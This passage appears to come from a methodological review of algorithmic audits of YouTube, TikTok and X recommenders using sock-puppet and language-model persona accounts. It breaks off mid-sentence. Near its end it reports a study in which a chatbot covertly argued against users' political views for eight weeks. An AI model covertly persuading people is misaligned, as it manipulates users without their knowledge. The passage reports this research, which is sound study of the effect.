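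They also counted recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had classed as conspiratorial, radical or otherwise problematic. This category is broad and includes QAnon, socialist and religious conservative channels. These recommendations made up at most 2.5% of the total at any step, but 36.1% of puppets received at least one. The puppets received about 90,000 of them, an average of 0.9 each. If YouTube had distributed them at random, about 59% of puppets would have received one. They went to fewer accounts, which received an average of about 2.5 each. An auditor studying repeated exposure needs to know how such recommendations are distributed across accounts, as well as their overall share.

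TikTok's feed gives users less choice over what comes next. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) reports 323 experiments over 27 weeks of the presidential campaign. According to the 2025 preprint, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, the team created 21 accounts a week. Eighteen trained for a day by watching up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos, with their locations set to New York, Texas or Georgia. The other three, all set to Georgia, had no political training. Every account then watched its "For You" feed for six days. Both partisan groups followed the same passive script during those six days, so the difference between their feeds came from the training, not from how they reacted to recommendations.

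The team attempted 567 runs, but lost many because the internet went out or TikTok shut accounts down. They paired Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week, and cut each pair's records to the same number of videos. Three language models then voted on the political leaning of each video that had an English transcript. These videos made up 22.8% of the distinct videos. The statistical tests compared groups of accounts instead of pooling all their videos.

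Republican-trained accounts received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic-trained accounts did. Democratic-trained accounts received about 7.5% more content favouring the other side, much of it attacks on Democrats. The team's write-up, *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, reports that anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of the videos shown to Democratic-trained accounts, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of those shown to Republican-trained accounts.

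Ibrahim and colleagues tried to explain the skew with 48 models based on engagement, such as likes, comments, shares and follower counts, but none predicted a skew as large as the real one. However, outsiders cannot see how long people watched each video, and watch time may differ between the parties' videos in ways that likes do not reveal. The Republican channels in the training videos were also more often run by independent creators, and the Democratic ones more often by officeholders, so TikTok may have responded partly to the type of creator.

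### When a language model judges each video

A script can train an account on a prepared list of videos, but it cannot easily classify an unfamiliar video that appears in the feed. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 for this task in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*. The model classified each video's topic and stance from its metadata and a transcript of its audio. If these matched the account's interests, the account watched the whole video, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise, the account skipped it after a second or two. On 350 videos that the researchers had labelled by hand, the model identified the contested topics with 95–98% accuracy and classified stances with 90–100% accuracy.

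The audit ran 68 US-based accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. It covered flat-earth beliefs, vaccination, climate change and US politics, with cooking as a neutral topic. Each account first used TikTok's search to find and watch 25 videos on each of its assigned interests, then browsed the "For You" feed for up to about an hour a day.

For 32 accounts trained on both cooking and a contested topic, videos on those two subjects soon made up about 70% of the feed, and nearly all of them were about cooking. Another 32 accounts were trained only on a contested topic, though they still liked any cooking videos that appeared. The number of on-topic videos these accounts received over 15 days varied greatly.

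| Contested topic (8 accounts each) | Videos on the topic |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

Pecher and colleagues interpret this as a "neutralising" effect on topics prone to misinformation. They doubt that popularity fully explains it, because hashtags about vaccines and US politics are similarly common. But the behaviour policy probably contributed. The accounts liked every cooking video, so TikTok kept receiving evidence of an interest in cooking, while the climate accounts had almost nothing on climate to like. Accounts that ignored cooking might have received more videos on their assigned topic. GPT-4.1 both steered the accounts and labelled the results, so if it failed to recognise an ironic video about climate change, the account would skip the video and the analysis would omit it.

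The remaining four accounts, trained equally on both sides of US politics, received more left-leaning than right-leaning videos (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻²²). That p-value cannot come from a test that counts each account as one observation, because an exact version of the test Pecher and colleagues used, comparing four values with four others, cannot produce a p-value below about 0.03. The result describes what those four accounts saw, but is much weaker evidence about what another four would see. Ibrahim and colleagues found the opposite lean, but the audits' dates and policies differ too much for either to refute the other.

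### Personas on X

Morosini and colleagues let a language model choose the response as well as judge the content. Their 14 personas have ages, races, education levels and home cities drawn from population data, and political outlooks drawn from the Pew Research Center's nine-group classification. One persona is a young Black woman in Tennessee with a bachelor's degree. Pew's label for her politics is "Outsider Left", meaning liberal but not fond of the Democratic Party.

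Each persona was a fixed prompt for GPT-4o. For every post, the model received the prompt, the text, the author's name and the numbers of likes, reposts and replies, then chose to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The researchers set the model's temperature to zero to make its choices as repeatable as possible. The model had no memory of earlier posts, so a persona's preferences could not change over time. The accounts read replies to 57.1% of posts, ignored 37.1% and liked 5.8%. They followed an author only 13 times in 243,259 responses.

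The main innovation is separating how an account behaves from what the platform knows about it. Suppose an auditor gives a "young" sock puppet a taste for dance clips and an "old" one a taste for gardening. If their feeds differ, the platform may have responded to the stated age or to the clips the accounts liked. Morosini and colleagues hold the behaviour policy constant and estimate:

effect = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

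Y is an outcome, such as the share of posts that are toxic, and E is its expected value, the average over many runs. The signals s₁ and s₀ are two versions of a detail the platform receives or infers, such as two birth dates, and π is the behaviour policy. GPT-4o plays the same young woman from Tennessee in all of that persona's accounts. Accounts in one group give X a birth date that makes her over 65, those in another give a man's name, and those in a third give a location in Arizona. A baseline group keeps all the original details.

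Accounts run with the same policy can still act differently. If X shows the "older" account different posts on the first day, the model reacts to those posts, and its reactions influence what X shows next. The estimate includes these knock-on effects, as it should if the question is how a change of age would affect someone's feed over several weeks.

The study was designed to run 20 accounts per persona in each of the four conditions, 1,120 in total, but verification failures reduced this to 826, or about 15 per persona in each condition. The accounts ran from November 5, 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to November 28, and used the ranked and chronological feeds in separate sessions. They stayed active for about 13 days on average, with no significant difference between conditions.

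### What X amplified

The table gives each amplification ratio minus 1, as a percentage.

| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Amplification (95% interval) | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% (14.4 to 69.7) | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% (23.7 to 41.6) | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% (15.8 to 31.9) | +22.3% | +24.5% |
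| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% (9.1 to 19.8) | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (−14.6 to 2.1) | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| From high-reach authors | 64.5% | +3.4% (−6.1 to 16.7) | −11.0% | +38.4% |

The ranked feed raised the share of toxic posts from 3.9% to about 5.4% and the share of polarising posts from 14.0% to about 18.5%. Toxic posts increased more in relative terms, but the ranked feed added about three times as many polarising posts as toxic ones.

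Morosini and colleagues calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling whole personas, because accounts with the same prompt behave alike. This is more cautious than resampling accounts or posts. Fourteen personas are few for this method, so the intervals may still be somewhat too narrow.

The averages hide differences between left-leaning and right-leaning personas. X's ranked feed contained far more toxic posts than the chronological feed for left-leaning personas, but not for right-leaning ones. It amplified right-leaning posts for both groups and reduced left-leaning posts for the right-leaning group, which personalisation alone would not readily explain. However, this comparison does not estimate the causal effect of ideology, because the eight left-leaning and six right-leaning personas have different prompts, so π changes as well as the platform's response. For example, if GPT-4o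 often opened the replies to hostile posts when it played a left-leaning user, X may have treated this as interest.

Amplification of polarising posts also fell as the accounts aged, from 48.4% on the first day to 32.8% over the first week, after which the estimate barely changed. A one-day audit of new accounts would therefore have overestimated longer-run amplification.

In the experiments on age, gender and location, Morosini and colleagues measured effects on algorithmic lift. Averaged across personas, most effects were close to zero. Two of the 18 were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one. An older stated age raised the lift for toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban location lowered it for polarising posts by 1.6 points. Neither effect remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

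Opposite effects could cancel out in these averages, so Morosini and colleagues also tested whether the persona-specific effects were jointly zero. They rejected that hypothesis for all six types of content. Of the 252 individual effects, 26 were significant at the 5% level, about twice as many as expected by chance.

The joint tests are better evidence than the count of 26 because they can allow for overlap between the comparisons. Each persona's three experimental groups share one baseline group of about 15 accounts, so an unusual baseline could make several effects look significant at once. Morosini and colleagues call the persona-level analysis exploratory, and the data do not establish which kinds of users X treats differently.

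All these data date from November 2024, when US politics was unusually prominent. The ranker that X published in 2026 may behave differently.

### Generated content as the varied factor

The same design could test what generated content adds to a feed by varying whether that content is present, instead of varying age or gender. This is harder than varying age because an auditor cannot remove generated items from a platform's supply. On a platform that lets users filter out generated items, as Deezer does for music, the auditor could turn the filter on for a random half of each persona's accounts. Without such a filter, the auditor could train half of the accounts on generated dieting videos and half on human-made ones, but this would test only whether an interest in generated videos leads to a different feed.

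With a filter, the auditor would estimate E[Y | present, π] − E[Y | absent, π]. Y should be a potential harm, such as the share of dieting videos, because a filter that works will obviously reduce the share of generated ones. If Y is the algorithmic lift, the result is the interaction contrast:

(Y11 − Y10) − (Y01 − Y00)

The first bracket is the lift with generated content, and the second is the lift without it. Suppose dieting videos make up 12% of the ranked feed and 6% of the chronological feed when generated items can appear, and 8% and 5% respectively when the filter is on. The lifts are 6 and 3 percentage points, so the contrast is 3 points. The calculation requires a filter that works on both feeds, and the contrast would still include any differences between the feeds' candidate pools.

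The filter may miss unlabelled AI-generated items, so some would remain in the feed and the estimate would probably be too small. Turning the filter on could also affect the ranker directly, if the platform treats the setting as information about the user. The auditor could test for this by checking whether human-made items that appear in both groups' feeds are ranked differently.

The language model that runs the accounts is a more serious problem. Morosini and colleagues point out that a constant bias in GPT-4o's choices cancels out when they compare accounts with the same persona. That works for age because the model is never shown the altered birth date. But it is shown the posts, and if it likes generated ones more often than a person would, its bias will affect only the group that receives them. Before the audit, the researchers could show the model pairs of generated and human-made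 posts on the same subject and compare how often it likes each kind. They would also have to decide whether to show the model AI labels, and do the same in both groups.

If the auditor varies the training videos instead, the two sets need to match in topic, length, popularity and type of creator, or the audit will have the kind of imbalance that Ibrahim and colleagues had between officeholders and independent creators. Both groups should also run over the same dates, since the release of a new generator could change the supply of videos within days.

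Finally, the audit needs enough accounts. Suppose the lift for dieting videos varies between accounts with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point contrast at the 5% significance level, the auditor would need about 98 accounts in each condition. With 15 accounts in each condition, the contrast would have to be about 5 points for the auditor to have the same chance of detecting it.

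## Whether test accounts can stand in for users

An audit with enough accounts can establish what a platform displayed to those accounts. Ecological validity is the degree to which the result also holds for real users in ordinary use. To get from a test account's feed to harm among users, an auditor has to assume four things:

1. The account behaves enough like a user.
2. The platform treats the account as it would treat that user.
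3. The result still holds when someone relies on it.
4. The exposure harms people.

Some claims need fewer of these assumptions than others, as three hypothetical ones show.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| TikTok's feed could fill up with dieting videos after an hour of watching them | The platform treated the account as a user |
| Teenagers who like dieting videos get feeds full of them | The account also behaves like those teenagers, and the feed has not changed since the audit |
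| Those feeds make eating disorders worse | The exposure also causes harm |

### Accounts with no history

An early dispute was over whether an account with no watch history could stand in for a user. In December 2019, Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev reported that YouTube's recommendations steered viewers away from radical channels and towards mainstream news. They had used an anonymous account of this kind to collect recommendations from about 800 political channels. Narayanan objected that studying YouTube without logging in left out how a user's history shapes the recommendations. Ledwich and Zaitsev had anticipated this objection, but thought YouTube was unlikely to apply very different criteria to logged-in users.

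Later evidence favours the objection. In test runs for *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) found that YouTube's recommendations followed an account's watch history differently depending on whether the account was logged in. Ledwich and Zaitsev later gave bots their own watch histories and found moderate filter bubbles for most, but weak ones for bots that watched conspiracy channels. Most of the studies covered by *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube recommendations and problematic content, did not consider personalisation.

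Haroon and colleagues trained their 100,000 puppets on watch histories to address this criticism. YouTube requires phone verification for each account, so they could not log the puppets in and relied on browser cookies to maintain the watch histories.

### The amplification paradox

A puppet with a history still needs a rule for choosing what to watch next, and many audits have used a simple one, such as always playing the top recommendation. Some of these audits found that the recommendations became more extreme, but browsing records suggested that real people mostly reached extreme videos in other ways, such as through links on other websites. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, asked how a recommender could favour extreme content without driving its consumption.

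One simulation had 600 users and 600 items on five political topics, from far left to far right. The far-left and far-right items appealed strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. The recommender offered each user 20 items at a time, based on what the ten most similar users had consumed.

In the first simulation, users picked at random from the 20 items, much as a simple bot would. Wherever they started, they gradually received more far-left and far-right items. For users who started with a far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. In the second simulation, users were more likely to pick items that appealed to them. On average, they consumed no more extreme content than if they had chosen from the whole catalogue according to their tastes, so by that standard the recommender did not amplify extreme content.

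The choice rule can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose one of 20 recommended videos is harmful and the other 19 are equally appealing. An account that picks at random chooses the harmful one 5% of the time. A user who finds it a tenth as appealing as the others chooses it 0.5% of the time, and a user who finds it five times as appealing chooses it 21% of the time. The random account therefore overstates the risk for most people and understates it for the few most attracted to the video.

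Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested only one set of parameters and compare their result to an existence proof. It shows that niche appeal could explain the conflicting findings, but not that it does. The explanation doesn't depend on the content being extreme, and they expect the same pattern for harmless niche subjects such as Japanese carpentry. Generated videos with mass appeal would differ, because an account that picked at random would, if anything, watch fewer of them than real users do.

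The simulation is also closer to YouTube's sidebar, where the user picks from a list, than to TikTok, where the next video starts automatically. A TikTok user sees at least the opening of whatever the ranker puts next, so an account that accepts every video reasonably approximates immediate exposure. But whether the user skips or keeps watching affects what comes later.

### Counterfactual bots

Hosseinmardi and colleagues (PNAS, 2024) replayed real users' viewing histories instead of inventing a user's tastes. From the desktop browsing records of 87,988 people in the United States between October 2021 and December 2022, they selected 125 histories of 120 YouTube videos each, mostly from people who watched far-right channels.

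For each history, four logged-in bots watched the first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the user's remaining 60 videos. The other three, the "counterfactual bots", ignored the user's remaining choices. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random video from the sidebar, and one took a random video from the homepage.

preference = partisanship of the user's videos − partisanship of the counterfactual bot's videos

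A positive value means the user's own path was more partisan than the recommender's. The average was positive for all three rules and larger for people who had watched more far-right videos. The paths differed little for centrist users. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that YouTube's recommender, if anything, moderates what partisan users watch.

This seems to conflict with the results of Haroon and colleagues because the two studies use different baselines. Haroon and colleagues compared puppets with different training and found that recommendations followed the training, with very-right puppets mostly receiving very-right videos as their first recommendation. They measured how closely recommendations followed training as a slope, where 1 would mean that recommendations were as partisan as the training videos and 0 that training made no difference. The slope was 0.58 for the first recommendation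 on the homepage and 0.36 for the first eight. Those recommendations were therefore partisan, but less so than the videos the puppets had been watching, as in the study with counterfactual bots.

The studies are harder to reconcile for centrist users. The first recommendation for Haroon and colleagues' centrist puppets was right-leaning or very right 44% of the time and centrist 30% of the time. Haroon and colleagues scored individual videos by their audience on Twitter, whereas Hosseinmardi and colleagues scored whole channels, so some of the disagreement may come from this difference in scoring.

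Auditors who replay real histories can also weight their results by how common each kind of history is. Hosseinmardi and colleagues did this because histories dominated by far-right videos made up 74% of their 125 but only 1.12% of the larger set they drew from. Suppose 30% of recommendations are far right for these viewers and 1% for everyone else. The simple average over the 125 histories would be about 22.5%, but the weighted average would be about 1.3%. An auditor who invents personas can't weight results this way without separate data on how many people behave like each one.

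The main weakness of the design is that people chose some of the videos in their real histories because YouTube had recommended them. If recommendations had made someone more partisan over several years, the experiment would count that as the person's own preference. It can detect what happens over the next 60 videos, but not a slow change in taste earlier. The recommender could also have a moderating effect on average and still offer a committed partisan something suitable every time. The experiment would not detect this, because none of the bots deliberately picked the most partisan recommendation.

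The method also has practical limits. The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, at half the original watch times, and the viewing histories exclude phone use. YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 to reduce viewing of borderline content, so the results provide little evidence about the earlier system that prompted the debate.

### Whether a persona's biases cancel out

An auditor can replay a viewing history only for items that somebody has already watched. Test accounts need another way to decide how to respond to new items, including newly generated ones, and auditors have begun to use language models for this. Critics doubt that a prompted model behaves like the person it portrays. In support of the method, Morosini and colleagues cite research in which GPT-3, given demographic backstories, approximated the distribution of human opinions on political and social questions.

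But answering a survey is not much like scrolling through a feed. The personas on X liked 5.8% of posts, while Narayanan puts the figure for users of most platforms at under 1%. The personas also considered every post in full, and they could not get bored with a subject because they had no memory.

The usual reply is that an audit needs only a fixed policy realistic enough to trigger personalisation, since constant biases cancel out in a comparison. Let Y₁ and Y₀ be the outcomes for real users in the two groups, and b₁ and b₀ the errors that come from using a persona instead:

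measured effect = (Y₁ + b₁) − (Y₀ + b₀) = (Y₁ − Y₀) + (b₁ − b₀)

The errors cancel only if b₁ equals b₀. Keeping the prompt fixed does not guarantee this, even in an experiment on stated age, where the posts are not the treatment. Suppose each like adds 0.2 percentage points of toxic content to a younger account's feed and 0.3 points to an older one's. Age then makes a difference of 0.1 points per hundred posts for users who like one post in a hundred, but 0.58 points for a persona that likes 5.8. The audit would get the direction of the effect right but overstate its size nearly sixfold.

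The reply is therefore adequate for showing that a platform responds to age, but weaker for estimating how much age matters to users. It is weakest when the treatment is generated content, because the model processes that content and may favour it.

### Personas that prefer machine-written text

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether language models favour text written by language models. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. The same models then chose between the human and machine versions, seeing each pair in both orders. Human research assistants also chose, without knowing which texts were machine-written.

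| Text written by GPT-4 | Chosen by models | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 89% | 36% |
| Abstracts | 78% | 61% |
| Film summaries | 70% | 58% |

The gap was smaller for abstracts and films, and it disappeared for film summaries written by GPT-3.5 (56% for models and 57% for people). The human figures are rough because only 13 people took part, with six judging each kind of text, but the gap of 53 percentage points for product descriptions is still too large to ignore.

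Suppose an account repeatedly chooses between a dieting post and a cooking post. People wrote both posts in the control group, while a generator wrote the dieting post in the treatment group. Assume that each extra dieting choice out of 100 raises the dieting share of the later feed by 0.1 percentage points. The 36% and 89% in the table come from the product descriptions, and the other figures are invented.

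| Who chooses | Dieting choices, human-written | Dieting choices, machine-written | Effect on dieting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 36 | −1.4 points |
| A model that likes dieting posts too much | 60 | 46 | −1.4 points |
| A model that prefers machine-written text | 50 | 89 | +3.9 points |

The model that chooses dieting posts too often is off by ten choices in both groups, so the error cancels and the audit gets the right answer. The model that is biased toward machine-written text is accurate in the control group but off by 53 choices in the treatment group. An audit using it would report that generated posts increase dieting content, when they reduce it for real users.

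Running the persona on a different company's model would probably not help. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 of the choices in Laurito and colleagues' data and found that the models shared a preference for machine-written text in general. Each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time. A model's extra preference for its own text was only about 2 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in the question, but the underlying data are public.

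All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may choose differently. Choosing between two descriptions is also a different task from deciding whether to like a single post. Żatuchin reports that, in the runs that recorded the order of the texts, order decided the outcome for a median of 40% of items. An agent that picks from a list of recommendations could therefore make the top positions look more or less influential than they are for people.

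A better remedy is to replay human responses. Before the audit, researchers could show matched generated and human-made posts on the subject to a panel of people, in a layout like the real feed, and record what they watched and liked. Each test account would then open the same posts and copy one panel member's responses. Any difference between the two groups of accounts would come from how people had responded and how the platform reacted to those responses.

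This works for training an account but not for the feed that follows, which will contain posts the panel never saw. The auditor could have the accounts record that feed without responding, but would then miss any later feedback. Alternatively, a language model could keep running the accounts, and the auditor could correct its responses. For example, if the panel liked 4% of generated posts and the persona likes 8%, the auditor could cancel half of those likes at random. That would correct the number of likes, but the remaining ones might still be on the wrong posts.

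Even a crude script could give a more accurate estimate than an uncorrected persona. If the script chose the dieting post 50 times in both groups, the estimated effect would be zero, which is closer to −1.4 than +3.9 is. But the auditor would miss any real difference in how people respond to generated content, which may be what they most want to know.

### Whether the platform treats the account as a user

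Realistic test accounts are of little use if the platform doesn't register what they do. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran automated accounts on TikTok's website in January and February 2025, then used European data protection law to request the data TikTok held on those accounts. The watch histories matched the bots' logs almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. Likes and follows were also missing for accounts that people operated by hand on the website, while those made in the mobile app appeared as expected.

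The missing records make it a serious possibility that the ranker ignored those actions, though they do not prove it. An auditor who compared an account that liked cat videos with one that only watched them might have been comparing two accounts that TikTok treated the same. The 2026 TikTok audit by Pecher and colleagues also used the website, but TikTok could have learned those accounts' interests from watch time even if it ignored every like.

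Platforms also try to remove automated accounts. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' bots towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards, and in Italy it banned them so quickly that the team could not run the audit there. They suspect that their proxy servers led to the bans, because some were not in the country the provider stated. Bans can bias a comparison if they affect one group more than another, and the later bans mostly affected accounts that watched videos without liking or following anything. A platform could also restrict a suspicious account without banning it, which would be harder to notice.

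Auditors can partly avoid these problems. TikTok banned none of Pecher and colleagues' 68 accounts. Hosseinmardi and colleagues reused more than 150 Google accounts, clearing the watch history before each run and checking that the first recommendations showed no trace of earlier subjects. Auditors can request an account's data afterwards to check what the platform recorded. They could also compare a few test accounts with volunteers who have similar histories, to find out whether the platform acted on that data as it normally would.

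### How long a finding lasts

Mosnar and colleagues set out to repeat two earlier TikTok audits, one of them more than three and a half years old. This took five months and about nine person-months of work. The code for one audit lacked essential parts, and the link to the other's code no longer worked. TikTok had changed as well. About one item in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 a livestream, and the structure of the web pages changed several times during the study.

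They also found a flaw in some earlier designs, in which bots spent less time watching videos that matched their supposed interests than watching other videos. Correcting such flaws improves an audit but makes its results harder to compare with those of the original.

The earlier audits found that following a creator affected recommendations more than watching or liking did. Mosnar and colleagues found that watching had the strongest effect. They also found that the feeds of accounts that behaved identically had an average hashtag similarity of about 10%, compared with 35% in the older study.

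TikTok may have changed its ranker to rely more on watch time, but the missing likes and follows could produce the same result. So could chance, since most of the scenarios used a single test account and a single control account. By one measure, watching selected videos for longer made the test and control feeds only 1–2% less similar. Mosnar and colleagues repeated some scenarios and found no significant differences between the repeats. This is reassuring, but it doesn't replace testing more accounts.

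The findings also depended on the measure. Personalised feeds should contain more niche videos, so one measure was how far the videos' average view count fell over time. It fell by 2% for accounts that watched random videos for longer and by 38% for their controls, which would suggest that longer watching made the feed less personalised, but comparing hashtags suggested that it made the feed more personalised.

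The replication therefore shows that these audits are fragile more clearly than it shows how TikTok changed. An older comparison still holds for its period if the two groups of accounts ran at the same time and differed in only one respect, and a regulator investigating that period may need nothing more. Claims about how the feed currently works need recent data. Mosnar and colleagues recommend running audits continuously, and publishing the code and the recommended items so that later researchers can tell a change in the content from a change in the algorithm.

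The videos used to train a test account can affect its homepage for longer than its sidebar recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues had bots watch 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switch to a centrist viewer's. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar recommendations looked like those of a centrist. The homepage changed more slowly and still included a few far-right videos after 90. Increasing the initial far-right viewing from 30 to 120 videos slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar. An audit's estimate of how long past viewing affects YouTube's recommendations therefore depends on which of the two it measures.

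### From exposure to harm

Even when an audit establishes what real users see, long exposure to that content may have only small effects. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

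Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. An auditor who counted only the weeks of exposure would have wrongly ranked the covert persuasion as more influential.

The chatbot argued only when the subject arose naturally, so some people may have met few covert arguments in eight weeks. The result therefore does not show that each argument was weak. The experiment was realistic in this respect, since people mostly don't discuss economic policy with chatbots, but a feed's ranker can show someone twenty videos on a subject that they never raised.

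Effects can also fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that conversations with AI shifted attitudes by 12.9 percentage points immediately afterwards, but by only 1.9 points at a later follow-up. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. A study that measured opinions only straight after exposure would greatly overestimate the lasting change.

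Evidence from recommended videos supports the same conclusion. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports an experiment in which researchers altered real YouTube recommendation networks. Participants could choose up to five videos in a session. After each video, some received four options that mostly shared its political perspective, while others received an even mix. The slanted recommendations had limited effects on polarisation, although a single session is a weak test of what years of use might do.

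All three studies measured attitudes or similar outcomes, and their results may not apply to other harms. Political views are often settled, and changing them takes persuasion. A scam advertisement needs to succeed only once to cost someone their savings, and the loss would remain at a follow-up four months later. Videos about extreme dieting might not affect most viewers but seriously harm someone with an eating disorder. A small average effect can hide such cases. For example, researchers would find an average shift of 0.034 standard deviations if about one person in 29 moved by a full standard deviation and nobody else moved.

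Average exposure can be just as misleading when harm depends on repetition. Suppose dieting videos harm people who see at least 100 a week, and two platforms each show their users an average of 20 a week. On one platform everyone sees 20, and nobody is harmed. On the other, one user in ten sees 200 and the rest see none, so a tenth of users are harmed. Auditors can use test accounts to find that a certain pattern of behaviour leads to 200 videos a week, but they need data from real users to learn how many people behave that way.

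## Experiments that vary the generator and the ranker together

To estimate the interaction contrast directly, an experimenter has to measure the same outcome with both components, with each one alone, and with neither. A narrow search found no study that had done this on a live platform. The published experiments it found vary one component and leave the other unchanged. For example, in a six-month experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their platform's default ranking or to one of five alternatives. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) studied AI writing tools on a researcher-built platform where participants held three ten-minute discussions. Neither design can establish whether ranking changes the effect of generated content.

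### Crossing two settings on one platform

Some platforms give users one setting that reduces AI content and another that turns off personalisation. An auditor can test all four combinations of these settings. Their effects are weaker than removing generated items from the platform's supply or switching off its ranker, which outsiders cannot do.

| | Personalisation off | Personalisation on |
|---|---|---|
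| AI content reduced | Y00 | Y01 |
| AI content at the default level | Y10 | Y11 |

The auditor creates accounts with the same stated age and country, trains them all on the same subject, such as dieting, and then randomly assigns each one to a cell. All the accounts follow the same behaviour policy over the same dates. This policy should preferably be a simple script, since a language model may favour generated posts. For each account, the auditor calculates one figure, such as the share of its feed that is about dieting.

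Suppose dieting videos make up 12% of the average feed with both settings at their defaults. They make up 8% with AI content reduced, 4% with personalisation off, and 2% with both changes. The contrast is 12 − 4 − 8 + 2, or 2 percentage points.

Turning personalisation off does not remove the influence of engagement, however. TikTok (2023) said its non-personalised feed for European users would show popular videos from the user's area and around the world. Comparing this feed with the personalised one would therefore measure how generated content interacts with personalisation, but would miss any harm from promoting whatever is popular.

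### Which platforms offer both settings

At least three platforms have some version of both, though none is ideal for an experiment.

| Platform | Way to reduce AI content | Alternative to the personalised feed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | A control under "Manage topics" | Popular videos, in the EU | The AI control may not work when personalisation is off |
| Pinterest | Controls for certain categories | A non-personalised feed, which EU law requires | Many subjects have no AI control |
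| Bluesky | A third-party labelling service | A chronological feed of followed accounts | The two feeds draw on different posts |

TikTok is the most useful of the three because of its audience and video format. In *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025), TikTok said it would start testing the AI control within weeks. In March, TikTok (2026) still described the control as a test in its announcement for Sub-Saharan Africa. The option to turn off personalisation is a European one, so an auditor would have to confirm that accounts in an EU country also have the AI control.

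Pinterest introduced its AI controls on October 16, 2025, according to PPC Land. Tom's Guide's *Tired of AI slop* lists beauty, art, fashion and home décor among the categories the controls cover. Those categories would suit an audit of body image better than one of health advice. The European Commission (2025) says platforms with over 45 million users in the EU must offer non-personalised feeds, and Pinterest is one of these platforms.

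Bluesky users can filter out AI content by subscribing to an outside labelling service, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. An outside service is useful for experiments because the auditor can inspect its labels and could even run it. Deezer also has a filter for AI music, but Deezer already keeps the tracks it detects out of its recommendations, so the filter would change little in a recommended playlist.

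### Checking what each setting does

A setting can exist without having much effect. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a review of audits under the Digital Services Act, quotes Meta's auditors at EY, who "inspected the Facebook service" and found that users could easily select another recommender option. *Beyond the Checkbox* points out that the value of such an option also depends on whether users understand it and notice a change. An auditor planning a four-cell experiment should first run a small pilot to measure how much the feed changes.

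Tests of other controls have had very different results. Mozilla's study of YouTube found that "don't recommend channel" was 43% effective and "not interested" only 11% (reported in Fortune, 2022). Kaplan, Patel and colleagues found a much larger effect on TikTok in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026). They trained an account on cooking videos, copied its history to six others, and had these respond to more cooking videos in three ways.

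| Response to cooking videos | Cooking share of the next 200 videos |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The effect often didn't last. In another test, accounts skipped videos on a subject for 200 videos and then began watching them again. They soon received significantly more videos on that subject than accounts that kept skipping, in all five runs for cooking, four of five for fitness and two of five for sports betting. Kaplan and colleagues treated the videos pooled from pairs of accounts as independent, so some of the differences are less certain than their tests imply. Still, the drop from 30.5% to 4.75% is large, and the return of skipped subjects is a good reason to measure a control's effect throughout an experiment instead of only on the first day.

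Kaplan and colleagues did not test TikTok's AI control, which may be weaker than what they tested. TikTok describes it as a way to tailor the feed "rather than removing or replacing content in feeds entirely". The control also presumably depends on TikTok recognising generated content. According to a summary by the IPTC, a standards body for news media, TikTok failed to recognise some images from Meta AI in a March 2026 test by Indicator. Coders in the pilot should therefore look for generated videos themselves instead of counting labels, both with personalisation on and with it off.

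### What an imperfect control does to the estimate

If the AI control removes the same fraction of generated content from both kinds of feed, the estimated contrast equals that fraction of the true one. If the fractions differ, the estimate can be wrong in either direction. Assume that the generator's effect is proportional to the amount of generated content. Then:

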